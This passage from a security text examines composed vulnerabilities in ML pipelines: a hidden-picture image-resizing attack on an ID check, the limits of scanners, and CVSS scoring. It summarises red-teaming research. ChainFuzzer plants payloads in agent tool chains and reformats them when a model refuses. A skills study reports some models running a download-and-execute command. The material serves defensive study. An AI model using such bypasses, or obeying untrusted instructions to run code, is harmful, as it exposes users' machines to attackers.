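A more specific rule could work, such as one that tells the analyser to report any path on which one picture goes to storage and a different one goes to the classifier. But only someone who had already noticed the assumption, for instance by following the data-flow procedure, would write such a rule.

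Model-file scanners look for unsafe code in saved models. Python programs often save models as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call functions, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. The scanner lists the functions the file would call and flags dangerous ones, without loading the file. Other formats, such as safetensors, avoid the problem by storing only numbers and descriptions of them.

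The scanner checks only for unsafe instructions. The ID-check classifier's file contains none, so it would pass. It would also pass if somebody had poisoned the classifier's training data, because poisoning changes the model's weights, which the scanner doesn't check.

**Component inventories**, such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), list each component in a product with its name, version, supplier and often its dependencies. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now also describe models and training datasets, and people often call an inventory that includes these an AI-BOM. An inventory gives a version matcher a reliable list to work from and lets a company quickly find which of its products contain Pillow, but it doesn't find vulnerabilities itself.

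An inventory of the ID-check pipeline would list the libraries, the classifier and perhaps the photos used to train it. It normally wouldn't record the upload size, the resizing method or which copy of the photo the auditors receive. Two companies could have identical inventories even if one shows its auditors the small copy and the other shows them the large one. Only the second has the problem, so nobody could detect it from the inventory alone.

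| Tool | What it examines | Result for the ID-check pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Version matching | Product names and versions | CVE-2026-25990 with Pillow 12.1.0, nothing after the upgrade |
| Static code analysis | Paths from outside data to dangerous operations | Nothing, unless somebody adds a rule about the two pictures |
| Model-file scanner | Functions that a model file calls when it loads | Nothing |
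| SBOM or AI-BOM | The list of components | A correct list, with no finding |

### Version matching depends on public records

A version matcher can also miss ordinary bugs if the public records lack product names it can use. The NVD identifies products with Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme. *Make Sense of It All* (2026), a blog post from BaseFortify, which sells vulnerability monitoring, gives the example of three organisations that record the same browser as "Google Chrome", "Chrome Browser" and "Chrome". A matcher can link all three to one CPE identifier. NVD staff add these identifiers to CVE records, along with the affected versions and sometimes conditions such as the operating system.

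Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized only some National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records for enrichment. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the criteria. A record qualifies if attackers are known to have exploited the vulnerability, if the US federal government uses the affected software, or if the software is "critical" under an executive order. Critical software includes operating systems, web browsers, backup tools and identity management systems.

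Machine-learning libraries are not a category on this list, but a library can count as critical if software on the list includes it and needs it to run. Records for widely used libraries such as PyTorch might also qualify because federal agencies use them. Records for less common libraries that load or convert models are less likely to qualify.

Records that don't qualify get the status "Not Scheduled" (NIST, *Vulnerability Status*). These records may lack product names, weakness types and scores unless the CNA supplied them. NIST also gave this status to its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026. On the day of the change, about 36% of the NVD's records (123,755 of 344,738) were "Not Scheduled", according to figures jericho copied from the NVD's dashboard (*nvd gives up*, 2026).

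NIST now reanalyses an enriched record after a change only if it knows that the change materially affects its own data. If a CNA later finds that more versions of a library are vulnerable, the NVD's product data could therefore stay out of date until somebody tells NIST.

The backlog of new records has continued to grow. By 19 October, the NVD had received 84,597 records in 2026 and analysed 40,770, according to dashboard figures in CrowdSec's *Pre-NVD Detection* (2026). In September, it analysed about a third as many records as it received. The dashboard showed far fewer unscheduled records in October (57,115) than in April, but NIST had meanwhile moved many older records to another status, so the drop doesn't mean it had caught up. The number of CVEs disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026).

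Missing CPE names matter less than they did in April. On 17 June, the NVD began publishing the list of affected products from the CVE record, a list the CNA usually supplies. This update changed about 95% of records, according to the NVD's news page. In BaseFortify's example, CVE-2026-12576 had no CPE data, but its record listed the Delta DVP80ES3 and versions up to 1.06.00. A customer with version 1.05.00 can therefore get a warning without waiting for NIST.

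The CNA's list is less uniform than CPE, so matching it to an inventory can require guesswork. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't address software identifiers.

A scanner for Python projects may not need CPE. BaseFortify acknowledges that packages and libraries often fit poorly into CPE-based inventories, and databases such as OSV identify them by package name. A machine-learning team should therefore find out which databases its scanner uses. It can test the scanner by installing Pillow 12.1.0 on an isolated machine and checking whether the scanner reports CVE-2026-25990.

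NIST doesn't think better records alone will be enough. In August, it asked for public comments by 13 October on modernizing the NVD, and its request described periodic scanning and static prioritization as increasingly inadequate (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). But even a complete, instantly updated NVD wouldn't help the ID-check company, because its private pipeline has no CVE record for a scanner to match.

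### Testing the whole pipeline against a written policy

An end-to-end test sends an input through the assembled pipeline and checks the result against the policy. The rule that decides whether a test has failed is called an oracle. For a composed vulnerability, the oracle must come from the policy, because every component still meets its own specification.

To test the ID-check policy, the tester repeats the impostor's trick with a photo of a specimen forgery, hiding one pixel of a genuine card in each 4×4 block. She submits the result through a test copy of the upload form. If the pipeline approves it, she needs an independent way to find out how the classifier labels the stored photo.

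She can shrink the stored photo again, this time by averaging all 16 pixels in each block, and give the result to the same classifier. The hidden picture contributes a sixteenth of each average, so the result mostly shows the forgery. If the original score was 0.97 and the new one is 0.2, the approval almost certainly broke the policy.

This oracle can raise false alarms. An ordinary photo of a genuine card might score 0.91 with one resizing method and 0.89 with another. The tester could ignore differences below 0.3, for example, and have a person examine the rest.

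The test should use the real upload form. If the form recompresses photos as JPEGs, for instance, it changes individual pixels and may spoil the attack. The form might also include a resizing step that the drawing left out.

The same kind of test can find the problem with averaging two models' scores. The tester submits a good forgery and checks the log. If the pipeline approved the forgery even though the classifier's own score was below 0.9, the approval broke the policy.

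The choice of inputs largely determines what a clean result means. Suppose the company tests 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary photos and finds no violation. If 1 in 1,000 such photos caused one, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate for ordinary photos is below 1 in 1,000. But the company learns nothing about the impostor, because her photo would never appear in a random sample of ordinary ones.

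### Comparing what each component receives

A tester can also look for mismatches without knowing a specific attack. She saves the exact image that reaches the classifier, shrinks the stored photo to the same size by averaging each block of pixels, and compares the two.

In most of an ordinary photo, neighbouring pixels are similar. If a block's brightness ranges from 195 to 205, the pixel the resizer copies is within 10 of the average. In an altered block, the average might be 190 while the classifier receives 40, a difference of 150. A photo with thousands of such differences is worth inspecting.

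Sharp edges and small print also produce large differences, so the tester should first count how many occur in ordinary photos of cards. A strict limit on that count would flag many honest customers, but a loose one could miss subtler attacks, such as the combined attack by Gao and colleagues.

This comparison takes little compute and can reveal accidental mismatches as well as attacks, but it doesn't find every problem in the ID-check pipeline. The stored and shrunken pictures may match closely even when an altered photo makes the classifier itself misjudge the card. In the variant that averages two scores, the pictures match and the mistake is in the arithmetic.

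### Searching over combinations

The ID-check pipeline is small enough to examine by hand. A larger system has too many combinations for that. With *n* components, the number of groups of size *k* is

C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!).

Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the order in which data passes through them matters, as it usually does, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible chains of three. At ten minutes per test, the 190 pairs would take about 32 hours and the 6,840 chains more than 47 days.

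Most of these chains can't occur, because one component's output never reaches the next. Suppose each of the 20 components receives data from two others. The pipeline then has only 20 × 2 = 40 direct connections and at most 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 chains of three. If four components can do serious harm, and the tester considers only chains that end in one of them, at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 remain, which would take less than three hours to test.

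Discarding chains this way requires an accurate list of connections. If the tester overlooks a file or database through which two components communicate, she will discard chains that could occur. The list of harmful components can also be incomplete, particularly when what counts as harmful depends on the business. A general-purpose tool wouldn't flag approving a customer as dangerous.

### ChainFuzzer: workflows across several tools

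*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses data-flow rules to test agents built on language models. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for this task, but together they let the author of a web page run code on the user's machine.

ChainFuzzer first searches the tools' source code for five kinds of dangerous operation that can end a chain: running a command, running program code, requesting a network address, filling in a template and querying a database. It keeps only the tools whose input can influence the operation. It then works backwards from them, connecting two tools if one returns something the other accepts or saves data the other can read later.

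These rules assume that the model between two tools could pass on any data of the right type. This lets the analysis follow data through the model, but it also produces chains that make no sense, so a second language model, GPT-4o, discards those that an agent would be unlikely to follow in a real task.

An agent may not follow the intended chain even when it can, so ChainFuzzer writes a request, records which tools the agent uses, and edits the request until the agent has followed the chain five times in a row. It then inserts a malicious payload, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool reads. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer splits, encodes or reformats the payload and tries again. It has a separate oracle for each kind of dangerous operation.

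The team tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. The applications had 998 tools in total, or about 50 each. Fifty tools allow 1,225 pairs and 117,600 ordered chains of three, but ChainFuzzer kept an average of only 119 chains per application, of any length. The results for all 20 applications were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Tools with a dangerous operation that their input can influence | 199 |
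| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Requests that made the agent follow a chain reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities that needed several tools | 302 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications. When the team removed the step that finds chains, they found 63 vulnerabilities instead of 365, so testing tools one at a time would have missed most of them.

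The full test took 68 hours and used 236,000 tool calls and 120.8 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. It averaged 3.4 hours per application, with the first vulnerability appearing after about 19 minutes. A company could run a test of this size before a major release, though perhaps not after every small change.

ChainFuzzer made few false connections between tools. Wu and colleagues checked 200 chains by hand and found 183 (91.5%) correct at every step. They didn't measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed, so an application with no findings could still have vulnerable chains.

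A tester who tried one obvious payload would often conclude that a vulnerable chain was safe. In the study's sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original payload worked in only 18.2% of trials, while modified versions worked in 88.6%.

Some of the 365 findings may be less serious than they sound. For the 121 command-execution findings, the oracle required only that text influenced by the payload reached the function that runs commands, without evidence that the command had done anything. Also, 225 of the vulnerabilities start with a malicious user, which is a serious problem for a hosted agent that serves strangers but less so for an agent on the user's own computer.

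It is also debatable how many of the 302 are composed vulnerabilities in the strict sense. If a tool should accept only safe commands but runs any text it receives, the tool is defective, and the chain is just a way to reach an ordinary bug. Wu and colleagues recommend restricting what such tools accept. If the tool is meant to run any command it receives, it works as specified, and the fault is in letting untrusted text reach it.

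ChainFuzzer would report nothing on the ID-check pipeline, because approving a customer isn't one of its five dangerous operations. A developer could add approval as a sixth, but would also need an oracle for deciding when an approval is wrong, and somebody would have to write the policy that the oracle applies.

### Skills that are safe alone and unsafe together

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler kind of combination. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent new abilities. If a user installs one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the network, the agent can leak a file, but checking each skill separately would find nothing wrong.

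The team collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and labelled each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or starting programs. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, which left 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%.

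Most of the warnings were wrong. The scanner searched the skills' code and documentation for patterns, so a sentence such as "no API keys needed" could count as evidence that a skill handles credentials. To measure the error, the team sampled 200 warnings, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each warning, and a person made the final decision. The team weighted the results by how common each combination was and estimated that 18.2% of warnings described a real risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

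The most common warning, about reading files and sending data, was correct in only 2 of 20 cases. The share of pairs with a real risk is harder to estimate because one pair can cause several warnings. Wang and colleagues put it at about 4%, assuming that the warnings about a pair are either all correct or all wrong.

Ten of the individually safe skills form 45 pairs. At the average rates, a user with those ten would have about ten flagged pairs, of which roughly two would be real risks, so many people would probably stop reading the warnings.

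Even the 18.2% is uncertain. One person made all the final decisions after seeing the models' opinions. That person agreed with the models in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other, which could mean that the models were right or that their opinions influenced the person. A second reviewer who hadn't seen those opinions would have made the estimate more reliable. The team also downloaded only 1,520 of the 5,128 skills it tried to collect, and most of the failures had no known cause.

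Even when the risk is real, an agent won't necessarily do harm. In one experiment, agents with a risky pair of skills received a direct request to download a script and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in 36 of 39 trials and only the download in the other three. In a later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times.

A control experiment with six models from other companies suggests that the skills mattered little. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The experiment therefore mainly measured whether a model would obey a dangerous request. It didn't include Haiku, and it counted the models' replies rather than their actions.

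For this kind of risk, a tool can check all installed skills at once instead of testing each pair and triple. If their capabilities together don't include a forbidden combination, no smaller group of them does either. For 20 skills, one check can replace separate checks of 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The team's checker took less than a millisecond for each new skill.

But checking the whole set soon becomes uninformative. In the full collection, the scanner labeled 70.5% of skills as able to send data over the network and 45.6% as able to read files. Ten skills chosen at random would include both capabilities more than 99% of the time. The check reports only combinations that the installed set didn't already have, so once a user has accepted a warning about this pair, further skills that read files or send data won't trigger it again. The checker can also list risky pairs separately, but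 that brings back the many false alarms.

A set of skills can also be dangerous in ways that a list of capabilities doesn't show. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes "trust transfer", in which a harmless-looking security result makes a later, riskier action seem legitimate. In its example, the path runs through a file audit, a security review and an access manager, and each passes when checked separately. The study measures what changes in the agent's environment when skills run one after another. A tester has to run the skills together and examine the result to find such failures.

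## Scoring the problem with CVSS

After a test gets a forged card approved, the investigator's managers will want to know how serious the problem is, and most security teams expect a CVSS base score. An analyst can defend a score of 0.0, 5.3, 8.6 or 10.0 for much the same behaviour, depending on whether they score the resizer, the classifier, the whole ID-check service or the algorithm that trained the classifier.

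### The CVSS 3.1 equations

Many scorers still use version 3.1, although FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* describes the base score as a measure of characteristics that stay constant over time and across users. The score assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" across the environments where the product runs. The analyst chooses an option for each of eight metrics, and every option except those for scope has a numerical weight.

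| Metric | What the analyst decides | Options and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), high 0.27 (0.50 if scope changes) |
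| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much harm the attack does to each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Analysts record their choices as a vector, such as AV:N/AC:L for a network attack of low complexity. The calculation has one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the first part is

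Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

The second part combines the three kinds of harm into one number, the impact sub-score (ISC):

ISC = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).

If the scope is unchanged, the remaining steps are

Impact = 6.42 × ISC

Base score = Impact + Exploitability.

If the scope changes, they are

Impact = 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC − 0.02)¹⁵

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability).

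The maximum score is 10, and the analyst rounds scores up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. If there is no impact, the score is 0 however easy the attack is.

The experts who maintain CVSS base its equations, including constants such as 7.52, on their own judgement rather than on data about real damage, because no ground truth for severity has been available (NIST, 2022). Nobody can therefore check a score of 8.6 against a measured severity, but it is still possible to ask whether two analysts would reach the same score and whether similar problems get similar scores.

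### One behaviour scored at four boundaries

The behaviour is that a customer submits a crafted photo and gets a forged card accepted as genuine. The attacker works over the internet, needs no existing access and needs no help from another person. The first four metrics are therefore AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N at every boundary, and the exploitability is always

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

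Suppose the analyst first scores the resizer alone. It returns exactly the picture its specification promises, with no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the score is 0.0. Such a score would rarely appear in public. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database doesn't assess vectors with no impact, because a problem that causes no harm shouldn't have a CVE record.

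If the classifier is assessed alone, the relevant attack is the altered photo that makes it misjudge the forged card, because the classifier scored the hidden picture correctly. The attack produces one false score, which has no effect until another component acts on it. The integrity impact is therefore low, and the scope is unchanged.

In the full service, the false score leads to an approval, and the company's account system opens an account in a false name. The attacker has chosen an outcome with serious consequences, so the integrity impact is high. If the account system controls its own access and relies on the ID check's result, the scope has changed.

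Spring and colleagues scored the training algorithm for VU#425163, the CERT/CC note on gradient descent. They gave the same answers to the first four metrics because in some plausible cases an attacker can force errors remotely, automatically and without logging in. They marked the scope as changed because an attack on the algorithm can alter the behaviour of a car or robot that contains the model. They rated the impact on integrity high because of misclassification, and the impact on availability high because the same flaw could make a self-driving car change lanes and crash.

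| What the analyst scores | Scope and harm | ISC | Impact | Sum | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizer | S:U, none | 0 | 0 | Not needed | 0.0 (none) |
| Classifier | S:U, I:L | 0.22 | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 | 1.412 + 3.887 = 5.299 | 5.3 (medium) |
| ID-check service | S:C, I:H | 0.56 | 7.52 × 0.531 − 3.25 × 0.54¹⁵ = 3.993 | 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510 | 8.6 (high) |
| Training algorithm | S:C, I:H, A:H | 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.8064 | 7.52 × 0.7774 − 3.25 × 0.7864¹⁵ = 5.758 | 1.08 × (5.758 + 3.887) = 10.417 | 10.0 (critical) |

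Spring and colleagues thought their score of 10.0 was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They suspected that the problem was with CVSS.

The scores also depend on choices that do not vary in the table. An analyst could argue that the attack on the classifier has high complexity, because the attacker must work out which changes to the photo will make this particular model misclassify it. The exploitability then falls to 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221. The classifier's score becomes 1.412 + 2.221 = 3.633, which rounds up to 3.7 and moves the problem from the medium band to the low one.

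### Why the scores differ so much

The phrase "reasonable worst case" is easy to apply to the flaw in Pillow, because many programs use the library to open pictures from strangers and an analyst can imagine what an attacker would do to one of them. But Spring and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say what is "reasonable" for an algorithm, because people can use it in so many contexts. The more general a component is, the more likely somebody uses it where a mistake would be disastrous. This pushes the score towards 10, even if a mistake would do little harm to most users.

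The same reasoning could also raise the resizer's score. If an attack requires a specific configuration, FIRST tells analysts to score the component as if it were in that configuration. The attack on the resizer works only in a pipeline that stores one picture and classifies another. The resizer should get the service's score of 8.6 if being part of such a pipeline counts as a configuration, but its score stays at 0.0 if that counts as someone else's design decision. FIRST's instruction makes sense for a product with a risky setting, but it's unclear how to apply it to a component that is dangerous only because of the components around it.

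The harm in the ID-check pipeline also occurs away from the mistake. CVSS 3.1 allows for this through scope, which depends on security authorities. A security authority is a mechanism, such as an operating system or an application, that decides who may use which resources. If the ID check and the customer accounts belong to a single application with one set of access rules, the scope is unchanged, and the service scores 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, or 7.5. If the company buys the ID check and connects it to a separate account system, the scope changes and the score is 8.6, although the impostor does the same thing and gets the same account.

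Developers of ordinary software have trouble with this boundary too. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum discussion about the wiki program XWiki, one participant says they had treated the scope as changed when an attacker could reach data elsewhere on the server. The project's security policy gave no guidance on this. Scope also accounted for part of the gap between EchoLeak's two scores. The difficulty is more common in machine-learning pipelines, because a model's output usually matters only through what another component does with it.

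Wrong decisions are also hard to describe as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The impostor doesn't read secret data or make the service unavailable. Integrity comes closest, but the database contains exactly what the approval code wrote, and nobody tampered with it afterwards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, distinguishes data integrity from system integrity, and Spring and colleagues suggest that machine-learning failures might justify a finer division like this. Accepting the impostor in the ID check would then count as a loss of system integrity but not of data integrity.

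CVSS has only three options for each kind of harm, so very different outcomes can also get the same rating. One false account counts as a high impact on integrity, and so does the ability to rewrite every customer's record. In the self-driving example, Spring and colleagues had to record a crash as a loss of availability, which describes the damage to the car but not the harm to the people inside.

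CVSS 3.1 also has no metric for an attack's success rate. Low attack complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success, and high attack complexity means some measurable effort must come first. FIRST states that the amount of effort doesn't matter. An attack that fools the classifier 4% of the time is far more dangerous if the company allows a hundred attempts than if it allows three, but the base vector is the same.

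Finally, base metrics are supposed to stay constant over time. Pillow 12.1.0 will always contain the PSD flaw, so a score for that version stays valid. But a company may retrain its classifier every week, and a photo that fools one version may fail on the next, while another photo begins to work. If an outside firm hosts the model and changes it without announcing a new version, readers can't tell which model the score describes. The hidden-picture attack is more stable because it depends on the resizer, so retraining the classifier wouldn't invalidate the service's score for that attack.

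### Rescoring the service in CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0 has 11 base metrics and calculates the score differently. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups, had experts compare their severity, and built a lookup table from the results. For the hidden picture in the ID-check service, the vector would be

AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:H/SA:N.

The last six metrics replace scope. VC, VI and VA describe harm to the vulnerable system, which here is the ID-check service. SC, SI and SA describe harm to subsequent systems, here the account system that relies on the approval. Integrity impact is high for both systems because the service issues a false approval (VI:H) and the account system then records a false customer (SI:H).

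An analyst who considers the accounts part of the service would write SI:N instead. The two analysts would still disagree, but a reader could see what they disagreed about, which is hidden by the single scope value in version 3.1. The security company Rapid7 (2023) calls the old scope metric "often criticized and misused" in its summary of the changes.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also divides the old complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker must get around, such as a secret key or a protection against memory attacks. Attack Requirements (AT) covers conditions that arise from how the system runs and weren't put there for security. The ID-check service has no defence against hidden pictures, so Attack Complexity is Low. The attack works on any installation of the service, so Attack Requirements is None.

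An altered photo aimed at the classifier would plausibly justify setting Attack Requirements to "present" if it works on some attempts and fails on others because of how the form recompresses it. That value can apply when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, so that the attack may need several launches. The usual example is a race condition, in which an attack works only if two events happen in the right order. The specification states that the time and number of attempts an attacker needs do not affect Attack Complexity.

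This lets the analyst distinguish an attack that must defeat a defence from one that only has to be repeated. But there are still only two options, so an attack that succeeds 4% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time could get the same vector.

The privilege rules in version 4.0 also suit the ID check better. An impostor may have to register before uploading a photo, which an analyst using version 3.1 might have counted as requiring low privileges. Version 4.0 makes clear that accounts people can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement.

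CVSS 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score. One, Safety, records whether an attack could injure people. It would be Negligible for the ID check and Present for the self-driving car, whose passengers could be hurt. Another, Automatable, records whether attackers could automate the attack across many targets. It would be Yes here, because a script could insert the hidden picture into any number of photos and submit them to every company that runs the same service.

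FIRST lets each organisation decide how much these answers matter, and a company that sorts its vulnerabilities by score alone will not see them. Safety can also affect the score in another way. Version 4.0 counts human safety among the possible subsequent systems, so an operator who adjusts the score for their own environment can mark harm there as a safety impact.

Version 4.0 doesn't solve the problem of general components. The base score still assumes a reasonable worst case across deployments. As in version 3.1, FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. That guidance would be a good reason to reject the 10.0 for gradient descent, since an analyst who knows only how a model was trained can't be confident that an attacker could cause a car crash. But an analyst who followed it would have nothing definite to score until somebody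 named a product.

### Studies of CVSS on attacks against language models

Researchers have also examined whether CVSS can tell one attack on a language model from another. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems. The types included jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning, and attempts to copy a model or recover its training data.

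The researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI choose the options. They averaged the answers and reviewed the reasoning. They then used entropy to measure how much each CVSS metric varied across attacks. Entropy is zero if every attack gets the same answer and grows as the answers become more evenly spread.

Most metrics varied little. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed neither privileges nor help from a user. Scope was the same for all eight attacks in four of the seven types. Each type also tended to harm one particular property. Copying a model, for instance, affected only confidentiality. Only attack complexity showed relatively high variation. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing scoring systems were inadequate for these attacks and suggested new metrics for success rates and for harms such as misinformation.

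The low variation is weaker evidence against CVSS than it seems. People use most language models over a network, so "network" is the correct attack vector for most attacks on them. A collection of 56 SQL injections would have shown a similar pattern, and few people would conclude that CVSS can't score SQL injection. The final scores also varied more than the individual metrics did, ranging from 5.3 to 9.3 among the eight poisoning attacks.

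The way the researchers obtained the scores also has problems. GPT-4o first answered that one type of jailbreak didn't affect integrity. The researchers then asked whether it did, given that the attacks manipulated the model's internal calculations, and GPT-4o changed its answer. This was a leading question, so the final agreement between the systems partly reflects the researchers' own opinion. The researchers had tested the method on nine vulnerabilities with published CVSS scores, and the AI systems reproduced the published answers exactly in seven cases. But those answers had been public for years, so the systems might have memorised them.

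Some of the arithmetic is wrong too. The paper's equation for unchanged scope includes the factor 1.08, which belongs only to changed scope, and its table of weights lists 0.22 for physical access instead of 0.20. Two of the jailbreaks have identical vectors but scores of 7.5 and 7.1. Another has a score of 5.4, but its vector gives 3.7, calculated as for the high-complexity attack on the classifier above. These errors don't affect the finding about the attack vector, which doesn't depend on the equations, but they make the individual scores unreliable.

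In March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi replied in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* that CVSS can be more informative if analysts score an attacker's whole path through a system. They modelled a healthcare assistant in which a language model works with patient records and outside tools. For each of three attacker goals, such as interfering with medical procedures, they drew a tree of possible steps toward it and gave each step the exploitability of a comparable published vulnerability.

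A path has the exploitability of its easiest step if the attacker can choose between several, or of its hardest if all are necessary. The analyst adds the impact score only once, at the attacker's goal. In the prompt-injection path, the attacker first needs a way to send prompts to the assistant. The easiest of five ways had an exploitability of 3.89, and so did the injection itself. A high impact on integrity with an unchanged scope added 3.60, so the path scored 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds to 7.5.

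Many of the other paths also scored about 7.5. CVSS gives the same score to any network attack that is easy, needs no privileges or user interaction, leaves the scope unchanged and does high harm to exactly one security property, whether it leaks records or blocks access to them. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that the clustering came from their modelling choices. They assumed easily reachable systems without defences and assigned one kind of harm to each goal.

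In their discussion, they also criticise CVSS 3.1 for having no direct way to describe behaviour such as prompts that run up enormous computing costs or agents that call each other in endless loops. Analysts have to approximate these with the existing metrics, which "compresses distinct LLM attack families into similar exploitability values". This is a plausible argument from experience with the method, but they didn't measure the compression separately from the study's own assumptions.

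The trees were more useful for comparing defences. Guardrails on the prompts reduced the exploitability of the prompt-injection path from 3.89 to 2.22, and protecting all five ways of reaching the assistant reduced it to 1.62. By the same equation, the base score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9 and 5.3 respectively. Oddly, an attack with five difficult steps scores the same as an attack with one, because a path takes the value of its hardest step.

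For a composed vulnerability, the method's main advantage is that it assigns harm to the attacker's goal. An analyst who applied it to the ID check would count the false account as the harm and treat the resizer only as a step that makes the path possible, so they wouldn't have to decide how much harm the resizer does by itself. They would still have to decide whether the scope changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi kept it unchanged throughout, which would give the ID-check service a score of 7.5, compared with 8.6 for a changed scope.

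### What the defenders of CVSS can answer

Much criticism of CVSS concerns its use as a measure of risk, which its maintainers advise against. CVSS measures the severity of a vulnerability, while risk also depends on who might attack, how likely they are to do so and what the organisation would lose. FIRST explicitly places monetary losses, the number of customers affected, and threats to life or property outside CVSS, and expects organisations to weigh these separately. Spring and colleagues likewise acknowledge that organisations are not supposed to set priorities by the base score alone, though many treat it as an important factor.

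According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the base score describes a reasonable worst case in an environment without protections, and the organisation that runs the product should then refine it. Version 4.0 labels a score CVSS-B if it uses base metrics alone and CVSS-BTE if it also uses threat and environmental metrics.

The environmental metrics can give different scores to cases that share a base score. Suppose a bank and a photography club both buy the packaged ID check, and both start from the 8.6. The bank sets its integrity requirement to high, which in version 3.1 multiplies the integrity weight of 0.56 by 1.5 and gives a modified ISC of 0.84. The club uses the check only to award a badge on its website, so it sets the requirement to low, which multiplies the weight by 0.5 and gives a modified ISC of 0.28.

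The environmental equation for changed scope is slightly different from the base equation:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC × 0.9731 − 0.02)¹³.

This gives an impact of 5.927 for the bank and 1.888 for the club. With the same exploitability as before, the bank's final score is 10.0 and the club's is 6.3. If the club also kept the accounts in the same application as the check, it could set the scope to unchanged, and its score would be 6.42 × 0.28 + 3.887 = 5.685, which rounds up to 5.7.

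NVD provides calculators for the threat, environmental and supplemental metrics but doesn't assess them itself, because it can't know each user's circumstances. An organisation that imports thousands of scores from the database will therefore work with base scores unless its staff add the other assessments. When a supplier withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst case. This cautious policy gives the highest scores to the products the public knows least about, and AI suppliers often disclose little about their models.

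The company that built the ID check for its own use is in a better position because it can fill in every metric itself. It has no supplier whose base score it must accept, and it knows its own upload limits, account system and likely losses. There is only one deployment, so the lack of a bound on the "reasonable worst case" hardly matters.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also addresses attacks with several steps, in sections on chained vulnerabilities, vulnerabilities in libraries, and telling vulnerable systems from subsequent ones. Chaining works well if each link is a vulnerability. For example, one flaw might let an outsider log in as an ordinary user, and another might let that user become an administrator. An analyst can score the two separately and then score the combined attack, using the ease of getting in and the harm an administrator could do.

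A composed vulnerability doesn't fit this chaining procedure, because its individual parts aren't vulnerabilities. The resizer scores 0.0, and the approval code does what the company wanted. The analyst must therefore score the assembled service directly. This is a minor obstacle, since CVSS allows a vulnerable system to be a whole application, but the analyst has to notice that the service is what needs a score.

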